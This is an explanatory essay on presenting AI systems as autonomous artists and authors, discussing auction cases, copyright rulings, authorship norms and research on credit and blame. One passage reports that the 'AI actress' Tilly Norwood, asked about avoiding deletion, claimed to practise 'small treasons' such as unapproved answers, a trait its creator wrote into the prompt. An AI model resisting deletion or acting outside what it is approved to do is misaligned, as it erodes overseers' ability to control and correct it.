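# Marketing AI Systems as Autonomous Creators: Effects on Credit, Blame, Moral Status and Support for Oversight

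## How AI systems came to be presented as artists and authors

Since the late 2010s, some auction houses, music promoters, artists and software developers have presented an artificial intelligence (AI) system as the artist or author of a work, rather than as a program people used to make it. The best-known early case is *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait of an imaginary gentleman that Christie's sold on 25 October 2018. The auction house had expected $7,000 to $10,000, but an anonymous telephone bidder paid $432,500 including fees, more than 40 times the estimate (Dobush, 2018, *There's Brewing Drama Behind That AI-Generated Painting Christie's Sold for $432,500*).

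Christie's advertised the portrait as the work of an artificial intelligence, telling readers in a website article, *Obvious and the interface between art and artificial intelligence*, that it was "not the product of a human mind". The sellers were Obvious, a Paris collective made up of Hugo Caselles-Dupré, Pierre Fautrel and Gauthier Vernier. Their motto was "creativity isn't only for humans", and their press release announced that "an artificial intelligence managed to create art". *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) collects these lines and news coverage of the portrait, including a report in which Fautrel explained that the software had "understood the rules of portraiture" and then generated new images by itself. Wording that presents the AI as the one who acts is agentive language. The signature also suggests that the AI was the artist, because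 a formula from the algorithm appears where a painter's name would. Christie's own press release, as reprinted by Art & Object (2018), lists Obvious as the print's "publisher" and mentions that it added the formula in ink.

The algorithm was a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of programs trained against each other. Caselles-Dupré told Christie's that one program, the generator, makes new images based on a set of examples, in this case 15,000 portraits from the 14th to the 20th century. The other, the discriminator, is trained to identify which images came from the generator. The collective has its result when the discriminator can no longer do this.

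Many people contributed to that process. Obvious tried nudes and landscapes before settling on portraits, and then selected, printed, promoted and sold the image. Ian Goodfellow invented the GAN, and Alec Radford, Luke Metz and Soumith Chintala developed the variant that generated the picture. Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist and programmer, wrote code for making Renaissance-style images with that variant and put it online, where Obvious found it and apparently reused it with light changes. Barrat complained that the collective "almost immediately started producing work identical to the outputs" of his own networks. The painters of the 15,000 portraits also contributed. Epstein and colleagues point out that neither Barrat nor the researchers received any of the money.

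Obvious did not quite believe its own slogan. Caselles-Dupré told Christie's that the machine was the artist if the artist is whoever creates the image, but that Obvious was if the artist is the one who "holds the vision and wants to share the message". The collective also admitted before the auction that it had worded its early press releases to catch the attention of journalists who were not answering its messages.

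In autonomous-creator framing, promoters present an AI system as the independent maker of a work and leave out the people involved or keep them in the background. In tool framing, they present the same system as an instrument that a person used to make the work. Promoters sometimes use both. In a statement that Epstein and colleagues reproduce, a Christie's spokesperson began with contemporary artists who use AI "as a tool" and ended by offering a work "that has entirely been realised by an algorithm".

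We cannot tell from the sale alone whether the framing raised the price, because nobody auctioned the same canvas under a different description. Christie's was also the first auction house to offer a work by an algorithm, and the bidder may have wanted to own the first such work.

### AI artists with names

Belamy's algorithm had no name and no personality. Later promoters supplied both, and mostly said openly that they were promoting an AI.

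Ai-Da is a humanoid robot that draws and paints using cameras in its eyes and robotic arms. The British gallerist Aidan Meller had the idea for it in 2019 and has branded it the first ultra-realistic robot artist in the world (Artnet News, *The First Work by A.I. Robot to Sell at Auction*). Almost 30 people worked with him to build it (Semafor, 2024, *AI robot's Turing portrait auctions for $1.1 million*). On 7 November 2024 Sotheby's sold the robot's portrait of the mathematician Alan Turing, *A.I. God*, for $1,084,800 (Fortune, 2024, *Robot artist Ai-Da's portrait of Alan Turing shatters auction records*), against an estimate of $120,000 to $180,000. Sotheby's page for the lot, *A.I. God. Portrait of Alan Turing*, lists the artist as "Ai-Da Robot (Aidan Meller)". After the sale, Meller said on Ai-Da Robot's website that the painting "raises questions about agency, as AI gains more power".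 In a 2022 speech to a House of Lords committee, the robot had said "I do not have subjective experiences" and "although I'm not alive, I can still create art" (Porterfield, 2024, *Painting by the AI robot Ai-Da sells for more than $1m*).

Botto is presented as independent in its whole working method. Mario Klingemann, a German artist, and the software collective ElevenYellow launched it in 2021. It writes text prompts for image generators such as Stable Diffusion and each week submits 350 of the results to a vote by members of BottoDAO, an online association. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is run by its members' votes, which in this case are proportional to the digital tokens each member holds. The week's winner is auctioned, and the votes help determine what Botto makes next. Chung and Holland, in *This artist has made millions of dollars. And it’s not even human*, put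 total sales at more than $6 million by March 2026, and the voters at about 5,000 active members out of 28,000.

Sotheby's (2024) wrote in its press release for a Botto sale that October that the system generates prompts and images "autonomously, without human intervention". The Art Newspaper (2025) called Botto "semi-autonomous", which seems fairer, because people decide which images reach the market and their votes shape later ones, though they do not touch the individual images. Botto's team has nonetheless claimed more independence for it over time. The team announced at the Art Basel fair in Hong Kong in March 2026 that Botto had for the first time chosen the theme of a 13-week working period without a vote. Simon Hudson, who helps run the project, told Chung and Holland that the system was "building its own intent and creative reasoning", and Klingemann compared talking to it with talking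 to a 16-year-old.

The practice has extended from making works to performing in them. In 2025 Eline van der Velden, a former actor who founded the London studio Particle6, unveiled Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated "AI actress". The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA soon declared that it did not consider Norwood an actor. The character's website, which Particle6 writes in the first person, presents Norwood as "an awareness project" that calls for "real rules on consent, likeness, credit and disclosure". In July 2026 the studio announced a feature film, *Misaligned*, with Norwood in the lead. Van der Velden's statement at the announcement was close to tool framing. *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film* (Cerullo, 2026) quotes her as saying that AI can support such films "only with substantial amounts of human craft, skill, judgment and time".

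That autumn's publicity presented Tilly Norwood as more than a piece of software. Particle6 gave the character a press conference in September, and *Tilly Norwood* (Ζώταλη, 2026) took its headline from the character's line that it was not just a technological experiment. The software answered questions in French, Italian and German but refused a request to improvise. In November, at the Web Summit conference in Lisbon, a journalist asked the character how it would avoid deletion. It replied that it had begun "practicing some very small treasons", such as giving answers nobody had approved. *AI actress Tilly Norwood hints that she can tell lies* (Edwards, 2026) put this in its headline and explained the mechanism further down. Norwood is a 15-page prompt, or set of written instructions, that Van der Velden refined over thousands of attempts and that works on any of the major language models.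 Van der Velden had written the fondness for small lies, the strongest apparent sign of a will of its own, into the prompt, and she told Edwards that "it's not something she developed independently".

### AI musicians, with and without the label

The Velvet Sundown appeared on the streaming service Spotify in June 2025 without any AI label. It was presented as a rock band with a "Verified Artist" profile, two albums released within a month, and four named members, including a "mellotron sorcerer", none of whom existed. Mouriquand (2025), in *The Velvet Sundown explained*, recounts how the band passed a million monthly listeners while Reddit users searched in vain for its history, and how the rival service Deezer flagged one album as entirely AI-generated. In early July the people behind the band rewrote its biography to describe "a synthetic music project guided by human creative direction"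 and AI tools "employed as creative instruments", but did not give their own names.

The indignant denials on X that Mouriquand quotes as the band's own were probably written by an impostor. *The Velvet Sundown*, from Berklee College of Music, explains that somebody using the pseudonym Andrew Frelon opened a fake X account and posed as the band's spokesperson, deceiving *Rolling Stone* among others. The project itself was still responsible for inventing the band's members and not mentioning AI.

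Passing an AI off as human differs from presenting it as an autonomous creator, although both hide the actual makers. Listeners who believe a band has four human members are crediting people, so their enthusiasm doesn't show that they would accept an AI as an artist. Much of the unlabelled music also has no real audience. *AI-generated music is here to stay* (GBH, 2025) reports that in August 2025 Deezer was finding nearly 30,000 AI-generated tracks among each day's uploads, about a fifth of the total, and judged some 70% of the streams of such music fraudulent. The uploaders had invented artists and used bots to play the songs so that they could collect the royalties.

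Xania Monet, an AI singer, was presented as an artist from early on. Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes the lyrics, and the music generator Suno turns them into vocals and instrumentals. Monet's Apple Music profile calls the singer an "AI figure presented as a contemporary R&B vocalist". Respers France, in *Xania Monet is the first AI-powered artist to debut on a Billboard*, reports that in 2025 Monet became the first known AI artist to reach a Billboard radio chart, and that the record label Hallwood Media offered a multimillion-dollar contract. Like Christie's, Jones mixes the framings of AI as creator and as tool. In a television interview that TheGrio (2025) quotes in *Victoria Monét sounds the alarm on Xania Monet*, she said that Xania was "an extension of me, so I look at her as a real person", and then that she regarded AI "as a tool, as an instrument".

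A disclosure on a profile page does not reach everybody. MusicRadar reports in *Xania is an extension of me* that when Jones mentioned Xania's fan letters in the same interview, the interviewer objected that the people writing them think Xania is a real person. Disclosure also does not determine framing, since a promoter who admits to using AI can present it as the artist, as Meller does, or as an instrument, as the Velvet Sundown's makers did after their admission.

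### What researchers measure

Psychologists use the term "mind perception" for how much mind people see in something. They usually measure it as perceived agency (the capacity to plan, decide and act) and perceived experience (the capacity to feel, for example, pain or pleasure). Anthropomorphism, a related and looser term, means attributing human traits such as intentions or feelings to something nonhuman.

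Promoters of AI artists mostly advertise the systems' agency rather than any capacity to feel. Ai-Da's speech in the House of Lords disclaimed experience but claimed the ability to create. When Edwards asked whether Norwood felt guilty about taking work from actors, the software generated a reply about not having "the hardware for it". Caselles-Dupré conceded to Christie's that the machine did not want to put emotions into its pictures. An audience that believed such publicity would conclude that the system decides and makes things, but would have little reason to think that it feels anything.

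Agency and experience bear on different moral questions. A moral agent is a being that others can hold responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being whose treatment matters for its own sake. Most adults are both, while a newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent. Studies measure moral status, the standing of a moral patient, by asking people how much moral consideration something deserves. Many philosophers tie that standing to sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. So a claim that an AI painted a picture bears fairly directly on whether people will hold the AI responsible for the picture. To change anyone's view of how we ought to treat the AI, the claim would have to do more, perhaps by leading people to infer that an AI that makes decisions also has feelings. The studies measure what people believe about the system, not whether those beliefs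 are correct.

Credit is responsibility for a good result, and blame is responsibility for a bad one. Some philosophers argue for a credit-blame asymmetry, in which users of generative AI can deserve full blame for bad output but less credit for good output. The way a study asks about responsibility also affects the answers. Participants who rate each party on a separate scale can give the AI more responsibility without giving the artist less, which is impossible when they divide a fixed sum. Epstein and colleagues used both methods, asking participants to rate the responsibility of the AI and of the people around it, and to divide a $400,000 award or fine among the people.

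Much of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which researchers randomly assign each participant one of several versions of a short story and ask everyone the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups should not differ on average in anything except the story, so the researchers can attribute a gap in the answers to it. Auction results and chart positions do not allow that inference. However, the experiments are artificial. Participants spend a few minutes on an invented artist in whom they have no stake, whereas a fan may follow Xania Monet for months. Real publicity might have a stronger effect than a vignette because it is repeated, or a weaker one because people distrust advertisers.

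An effect size expresses how large a difference is. The most common measure, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers typically vary. If one group rates an AI's responsibility at 4.0 on a seven-point scale, the other rates it at 4.6, and the standard deviation is 1.2, then *d* is 0.6 divided by 1.2, or 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even with a medium effect, the groups overlap heavily. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. Statistical significance instead concerns how easily chance alone could have produced the difference, so in a very large sample even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

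### Changing the words and changing the events

Two versions of a vignette can differ in how they describe the AI's part in the work, or in what that part was. Researchers can isolate the effect of marketing language only if they change the description and leave the events alone. Take this invented pair:

- Lena described a harbour at dusk and used an image program to paint it.
- Lena described a harbour at dusk, and an image program painted it.

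Lena and the program do the same things in both sentences, but the second makes the program the subject of the verb. If its readers give the program more credit, the wording is responsible. But suppose the second sentence also included the fact that the program had picked the harbour without consulting Lena. That fact bears on who deserves the credit, so readers might reasonably give the program more. The experiment would then show how people respond to a more independent machine, but not how publicity changes their view of an ordinary one.

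Publicity often mixes agentive language with factual claims about what the AI did. "An artificial intelligence managed to create art" is agentive language for a process that could also be described as three people using a GAN. The announcement that Botto chose its own theme is a factual claim, whose truth doesn't depend on the wording. A study in which the AI acts without instructions is therefore a better guide to Botto, if the team's account is right, than to Belamy. Epstein and colleagues varied the language, calling the AI a tool for some readers and an artist for others, so their experiment bears directly on the Belamy publicity.

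The line is not perfectly clear, because people read more into a sentence than it states. Someone who reads that an image program painted the harbour may assume Lena did less than she did, although the sentence doesn't state that. This inference is still an effect of the wording, and very likely a large part of how such marketing works. Researchers can check for it by asking participants afterwards what they think Lena contributed. Studies that label one picture as a person's work and another as an AI's test something different, since they change who the maker is said to be, not how the maker is described. They are evidence about how people value AI art in general.

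## The argument for naming an AI system as the creator

Promoters have a commercial reason to call an AI system an artist, but some people defend the practice on principle. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a generative system called the Creativity Machine, and in May 2019 he applied to register the copyright in a picture titled *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named the machine as the author and himself only as the owner, and he described the work as "2-D artwork, Created autonomously by machine". The US Copyright Office refused because no human had created the picture. Thaler accepted that but disputed the rule that an author must be human.

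Thaler argued that a machine can be an author because a dictionary defines an author as one that originates or creates something. He added that American law already treats some non-humans as authors, since a company counts as the author of what its employees make for it, and that denying protection to machine-made works would give people less reason to build and run the machines. When the Copyright Office relied on an 1884 Supreme Court decision about photography, he replied that opinions "from the Gilded Age" could not settle a question about computers. He never asked for the machine to own anything. His position is appealing for its candour, because if the machine really made the picture alone, an applicant who named a person as the author would be misdescribing it.

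### How the US courts answered Thaler

A federal district court upheld the refusal in 2023, and the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit affirmed on 18 March 2025. Judge Patricia Millett's opinion for the appeal court, *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), rests on the wording of the Copyright Act of 1976. The Act does not define "author", but it gives authors property, measures protection by their lifespans, lets their widows and children inherit certain rights, and refers to joint authors' intention to merge their work. Wherever it mentions machines, it treats them as tools. Millett conceded that no single feature is essential, since some authors have no children, and married women in the 19th century wrote copyrightable books when they could not own the copyrights. She concluded that the provisions, taken together, make sense only if authors are human.

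Millett also answered Thaler's other points. The Act says that an employer is "considered" the author of an employee's work, and she read that word as passing on a right that began with a human creator. Denying machines copyright would not discourage them, because machines do not respond to economic incentives. People who use AI can still register works they author.

Thaler then asked the Supreme Court whether copyright can cover AI output that lacks "a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person" (quoted by the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works*, 2026). The Court denied the petition without comment on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, had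 recommended denial (IPWatchdog, *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image*, 2026). The denial leaves the appeal ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning, and Morgan Lewis points out that the justices could still take up human authorship in another case.

### "Not an author in law" and "did not make it"

None of these judges held that a person had made the picture. Millett began her account of the facts by writing that the Creativity Machine "made a picture", and later held that it could not be the picture's author. These statements are compatible because authorship under the Act is a legal status, and Congress decides who can hold it. She also cites a case about a macaque that had photographed itself with a wildlife photographer's camera. The monkey could not sue for infringement, but that did not settle who had taken the photographs.

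The rulings in the best-known legal claim of machine authorship also do not confirm that the machine worked alone. The Copyright Office and the judges accepted Thaler's statement that it had, without examining whether it was true. Once in court, Thaler gave a different account, also arguing that the picture deserved protection because he had "provided instructions and directed his AI". The district court refused to consider this argument because he had not raised it with the Office, and the appeal court let that refusal stand.

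A commentary on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, argues that the ruling will have little practical effect because users can name themselves as authors. That may understate the remaining difficulty. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), the US Copyright Office concluded that people own whatever they themselves express in a work, including a creative selection or arrangement of AI output, but that prompts alone do not give them enough control over what current systems produce. Someone who types one prompt and keeps the result therefore has a picture that an AI system produced but that has no legal author.

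### Colton's test for software artists

Simon Colton, a computer scientist then at Imperial College London, asked what software would have to do to deserve to be called an artist. His candidate was The Painting Fool, which he and his colleagues began developing in 2001, according to Art Electronic Media's *The Painting Fool*. The program divides a digital image into regions of colour and fills them with simulated paint, pencil or pastel.

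In *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, Colton (2008) argues that people value how a work was made as well as how it looks. He imagines an art-lover looking at two paintings of apparently random dots. One painter explains that each dot stands for a friend, with its colour showing how the painter feels about that friend and its position showing how close they are. The other painter dabbed on random colours. The art-lover wants only the first painting, and buys neither when nobody can tell which is which. Colton thinks this is perfectly reasonable. But most people assume that software cannot be creative, so they rate its pictures low, and then treat the pictures' supposed poor quality as proof that the software is not creative. To break this circle, he proposes telling audiences how the program works, in terms they would use for a painter.

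Colton argues that creativity requires skill, appreciation and imagination. A painter without skill would produce nothing, one without appreciation would produce nothing of value, and one without imagination would produce only pastiches. He compares the three to the legs of a tripod, which falls over if one is missing. The programmer, the software and the audience may each contribute to every leg, but he says we should consider the software creative if it shows all three qualities itself, whatever the people did. He notes that we don't normally attribute a student's creativity to the teacher, though he grants that programmers train software far more explicitly than teachers train students.

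The test excludes some systems. Colton found that AARON, a painting program the artist Harold Cohen developed over decades, produced imaginative scenes and painted them skilfully. But AARON could not judge which of its pictures were good, and Cohen decided each morning what to keep. By the same reasoning Botto looks doubtful, since its voters do much of the judging. *Edmond de Belamy* is a harder case, because the discriminator judged images, though only by whether they could pass for training examples.

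In other cases the bar seems low. Colton was willing to call a program creative for turning photographs into cubist-style pictures, partly because it detected the important parts of the image, which he counted as appreciation. Plenty of photo software could meet that bar. *Building Platform Technologies for Symbiotic Creativity in Hong Kong* (2023), which adapts a later hierarchy of Colton's, reserves the word "artistic" for systems that invent their own aesthetic standards and rank their output by them. Colton's team had already taken a step in that direction by using another of its programs to generate the standards by which The Painting Fool composed scenes.

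Colton admitted in 2008 that The Painting Fool did not yet meet the criteria of showing skill, appreciation and imagination at the same time. His team was already presenting it "as an artist rather than a program", on a website written in its voice. He believed that people valued the pictures more after watching the program add each stroke, but had only anecdotal evidence for this. He also warned that too much information about the process might strengthen the impression that the software merely follows instructions. If he was right, the software's reputation for creativity depends partly on how much its promoters leave out, which is awkward for a theory that asks people to judge art by how it was made.

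### An author that answers for nothing

Colton's premise about appreciation also supports a more modest reason for naming the system. A viewer who believes that a painter chose every colour in a picture composed by a program will look for intentions and hard-won technique that are not there, and will misunderstand the picture. Naming the program as the author corrects this mistake, and need not imply that the program is responsible for anything. Similarly, parents call a four-year-old's drawing the child's work, and admire it as such, without holding the child accountable if it is unflattering.

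"Author" can therefore mean the source of a work's features or the party who answers for it, and a machine could be the source without being answerable for the work. OpenAI applied this distinction to mathematics in August 2026, when it published ten results generated by an unreleased model. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI argued that people who signed a proof its model had produced alone would give a false picture of what the model had done, and of real intellectual work by humans. Its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts, and the company wrote that "we take responsibility for their correctness".

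OpenAI sells the kind of system it was crediting, so the principle suits its business, but it is still sound because it would also stop researchers from passing off a machine's proof as their own. The company soon had to act on its promise. In October it released hundreds more manuscripts and withdrew three of them within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. The company answered for the mistake, although the model had produced the mathematics. Only experiments can show whether ordinary audiences also separate credit from blame, or start blaming whatever they hear called the author.

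### When the claim is accurate

The claim that an AI made something by itself can cover choosing what to make, coming up with the content, picking among the results and checking or finishing them. In 2018 Obvious did most of this for *Belamy*, except generate the image. Mathematics is now a cleaner test than art, because the question is fixed beforehand and whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on taste.

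People were still closely involved early in 2026. That February OpenAI published its attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research problems, and believed that at least five were probably correct. It added example prompts meant to simulate what *First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) calls "our manual interactions with the models". By October much less human involvement was necessary. OpenAI's 6 October release contained 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

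A single prompt could in principle contain the crucial idea, but the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of a prompt OpenAI had published with another successful proof was "scaffolding" to make the model put in the effort. The October proofs are better evidence that the ideas were the model's. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of them so far. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is even to approximate the answers to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, told Aaronson that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike those her field had used. If no human understood the argument, it is hard to see how one could have supplied its central idea.

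People still contributed a good deal around the proofs. Mathematicians had posed the problems and written the literature that the model learned from. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and published results on roughly one in eleven. But we credit a human mathematician with a proof even when someone else posed the problem and other people's papers suggested the methods. By that standard, it is accurate to say that the model produced these proofs, though saying that it ran the project would be an exaggeration.

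This applies only partly to art. Sorting correct proofs from incorrect ones takes no taste, and a computer can often do it. Picking the best of a thousand portraits is an aesthetic judgement, part of what Colton calls appreciation. A person who prompts an image generator once and keeps the first result has added little, while one who sifts through thousands has made some of the decisions that determined the final picture. Credit should depend on who did the choosing, however capable the model is, and an audience cannot learn that from the system's name.

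Researchers who use AI now often describe the division of labour in their papers. On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). It solves the decades-old problem of finding the cheapest way to connect a network, without random choices, in time proportional to the network's size. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (quoted in Aaronson, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026) and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), another paper on network algorithms, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 discovered an initial algorithm, which the researchers simplified, replacing one of its subroutines. For *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), the researchers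 developed the ideas "through discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra", which makes it hard to say whose ideas they were.

Of these three papers, only Khanna, Putterman and Song's comes close to justifying autonomous-creator framing, and only for the main ideas. Yet Khanna, Putterman and Song signed it as its authors. Since they had just said that the ideas were not theirs, they probably meant that they had checked the work and would answer for it, which is also how many opponents of AI authorship understand the word "author".

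## The argument that the label hides the people involved

Opponents of autonomous-creator framing usually start from this sense of "author", as the person who answers for a work. They argue that art is something social beings make for one another, so a program that generates pictures is not an artist. They also argue that describing the program in human terms draws attention away from the people who built it, chose it and profit from it. When something goes wrong, those people are harder to hold to account, and others may blame whoever was closest to the failure. This concern about accountability doesn't depend on the claim about art, because it applies just as much to an algorithm that grants loans.

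### Art as something people do for each other

Aaron Hertzmann, a computer scientist at Adobe Research, defines art in *Can Computers Create Art?* (2018) as an interaction between social agents, meaning beings that others consider worthy of empathy and ethical consideration. By this definition, a child's drawing is art even if only the family cares about it, but the Grand Canyon is not art, however much it moves people.

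Hertzmann can use this theory to answer tests like Colton's. We judge artists' work by qualities such as skill and originality, but a person can be an artist without them. A painter who has sold tourists the same landscape for years is still an artist. If those qualities don't make a person an artist, it is hard to see why they would make a program one. Hertzmann also predicted that algorithms would remain tools for the foreseeable future. The proofs of autumn 2026 have overtaken that forecast, at least in mathematics, but they don't undermine his theory, because he never argued that programs fail to be artists for lack of skill.

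Hertzmann applied the theory to an imaginary gallery exhibit, the Intent Machine, which would pick a theme and an attitude at random, hire online workers to make and rate images, and generate its own artist's statements. Even if the gallery credited the machine, he expected most people who knew how it worked to call its builder the real artist. Botto, launched three years later, has a similar design. In *Aaron Hertzmann on Caring about People*, Bauman (2026) asked him whether AI agents that interact with people might change his mind. Hertzmann replied that Botto has more autonomy than works whose artist writes the code, runs it and selects the results, but about as much as Electric Sheep, a 1990s program by Scott Draves that evolved images using feedback from its users. He said that Klingemann set Botto up and that it cannot announce that it is "sick of taking human input". The theme Botto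 chose without a vote that March is a counterexample only if the software, rather than its team, decided to drop the vote.

The theory has the awkward consequence that successful publicity could make its own claim true, if a program becomes a social agent once people regard it as one. Hertzmann partly accepts this. He told Bauman that the more people treat AI agents like people, the more they would accept them as artists, and that he finds the trend scary. He thinks they would be mistaken. He believes that anyone persuaded that a shallow AI is an artist will also wrongly attribute feelings and ethical weight to it, so he considers it unethical to call it an artist. He adds that the label takes credit from the system's designers. Both objections are predictions about audiences, and someone who rejects his definition of art could still accept them.

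### From human-like language to the nearest human

Watson (2019), in *The Rhetoric and Reality of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence*, warns against describing algorithms in human terms. His reason, as quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2020), is that algorithms can act only because "we have deliberately outsourced some task to the machine".

The sentence "the algorithm refused the loan" may be accurate, but it omits the bank's decision to let an algorithm refuse loans, and a rejected applicant would need to challenge the bank. "An artificial intelligence managed to create art" similarly omits Obvious's decisions and Barrat's code.

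Agentive language need not have this effect. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026) analyses the wording of research on generative AI in higher education. The texts describe AI as generating, supporting and sometimes evaluating, but none makes it strictly responsible for anything, and the only clause about its accountability denies that it has any. However, academics writing for other academics are a favourable case, and even they did not always make clear whether "AI evaluates" describes a function or transfers a duty to AI. An auction catalogue gives readers less help in telling the two apart.

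The last step of the argument is about who gets blamed. Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, summarises the idea as excessive responsibility placed on the nearest human operator.

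Driving studies give this argument mixed support. Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Owning what one did not make*, cite one study in which people blamed human drivers more than their automated cars when both had made mistakes, and another in which people blamed drivers for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. But *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites a study whose participants blamed automated drivers more in every situation it covered.

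*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment on AI harms in which researchers added the AI's developer to the chain of events. Participants then rated the human user's part lower, clearly so when the AI had a moderate degree of agency and less clearly when it had little, while their judgements of the AI hardly changed. Omitting the developer from a story may therefore leave the user with some of the developer's share. The scenarios involved harm, so they provide little direct evidence about who gets blamed for a picture.

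The idea of the moral crumple zone fits some cases in art better than others. It describes someone like a junior employee who operates a system that managers bought and is blamed when it fails. Obvious was the closest to *Edmond de Belamy*, but the collective had also written the slogans and taken the money, so blaming it would hardly have been unfair. Unfair blame is a greater danger when a large company supplies the system and a user with little control over it publishes the result, especially as some companies have already blamed their chatbots for errors.

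### Why an author has to answer for the work

Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, treats authorship as a position of accountability. An author has to be able to defend the work, respond to challenges, revise or retract it, and bear the consequences. Someone who finds a mistake in the work, or finds that it copies their own, can then complain to a person who can do something about it.

Scientific publishers require authors to be accountable for their work. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) apply the four authorship criteria recommended by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. They think a model can arguably meet two of them, contributing to the research and drafting the manuscript. A model can also be made to output its approval of the final version,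 but that approval commits nobody to anything. A model fails the fourth criterion, being accountable for the accuracy and integrity of the work, so *Nature* and *Science* refuse to list models as authors. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, also rejects AI authorship.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has added a rule for 2027 that a human author must explain each paper on video. The author need not have come up with the ideas. Khanna, Putterman and Song could presumably meet this requirement, since they checked and simplified an argument they attribute to an AI, but someone who submitted a proof that no human understands could not.

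A current model can often explain a proof and repair a mistake in it, but it has no money to pay damages and no career to lose, so whoever deploys it ends up answering for its work, as OpenAI did when it withdrew three manuscripts. The case against AI authors therefore increasingly rests on their inability to bear consequences. Porsdam Mann and colleagues also wrote in 2023 that language models cannot assess the quality of the information they use, but that claim has become much less convincing.

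These points apply only partly to art. Art has no equivalent of retracting a paper over a sign error, and painters have no duty to supply a video. However, a picture can copy another artist's work or defame its subject, and its seller can misdescribe how it was made. Barrat had a complaint of this kind about *Belamy*, and he could pursue it only because he knew which people were behind the algorithm.

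### Who gets the credit that the user does not deserve

The credit-blame asymmetry explains why a person can remain answerable for work that deserves little praise. Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that, by ordinary standards of responsibility, people can deserve blame for a bad result they did not intend if they were reckless or negligent. To deserve credit for a good result, they must have put in effort, shown talent or made a sacrifice. Generative AI reduces the need for all three, but it doesn't make carelessness more excusable. They write in the published version, quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (2023), that using generative AI "elevates the bar for earning credit" and leaves the standards for blame unchanged.

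Suppose a student prompts a chatbot for an essay and publishes it unread. The student can take little pride in the essay if it is brilliant, but is to blame for not checking it if it libels somebody.

If the student has not earned the credit, it does not follow that the AI has, because sometimes nobody earns it. Someone who picks up a beautiful stone on a beach earns no praise for its shape, and neither does the sea, but they are to blame if they throw it through a window. Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept that credit can go unearned when they write that a work with too little human input "remains authorless". They also predict "achievement gaps", in which no worker can claim a useful result as an achievement.

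But the argument doesn't rule out credit for the AI either. Porsdam Mann and colleagues require effort, talent or sacrifice for credit, and a system that proves the Unique Games Conjecture seems to have displayed talent. We need a further condition to deny it credit, for example that only a moral agent can deserve praise. That condition may well be right, but defenders of AI authorship would dispute it. Some of the missing credit may also belong to other people, such as the model's developers or the artists whose work trained it.

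Cao describes the user's position as "losing on both sides", but gives a somewhat different reason, that the public and institutions attribute the good parts of a work partly to the system. This claim concerns what observers do, whereas Porsdam Mann and colleagues mainly discuss what users deserve. Hong and colleagues distinguish these questions. They call the asymmetry a conceptual argument rather than an established general effect, and propose comparing a person who delegates work to an AI with one who delegates the same work to a human. If observers behave as the theory suggests, using the AI should reduce credit for good results more than it reduces blame for harmful ones. Some of the philosophers who developed the theory have since measured credit and blame for AI users.

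A promoter who names an AI as the artist may be right to decline praise for the work, but naming the AI does not free the promoter from blame.

### Rocket's byline

Allanweird, a Costa Rican artist and designer, built a persona called Rocket inside his ChatGPT account over years of conversations, and signs pictures "Allanweird + Rocket". In October 2026 a journalist asked Rocket for the strongest argument against giving it artistic credit (Schrader, 2026, *The A.I. an artist calls his brother questions its credit*). Rocket replied that "Allanweird, created with ChatGPT" would disclose the process accurately, while the joint signature "could misleadingly suggest two independently situated artists".

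Schrader had asked for the opposing case, which a chatbot will usually supply on request, so the reply was not a confession. Allanweird had also prepared the software by giving it files of 1,148 past conversations and describing their work as a "mutual creative contribution".

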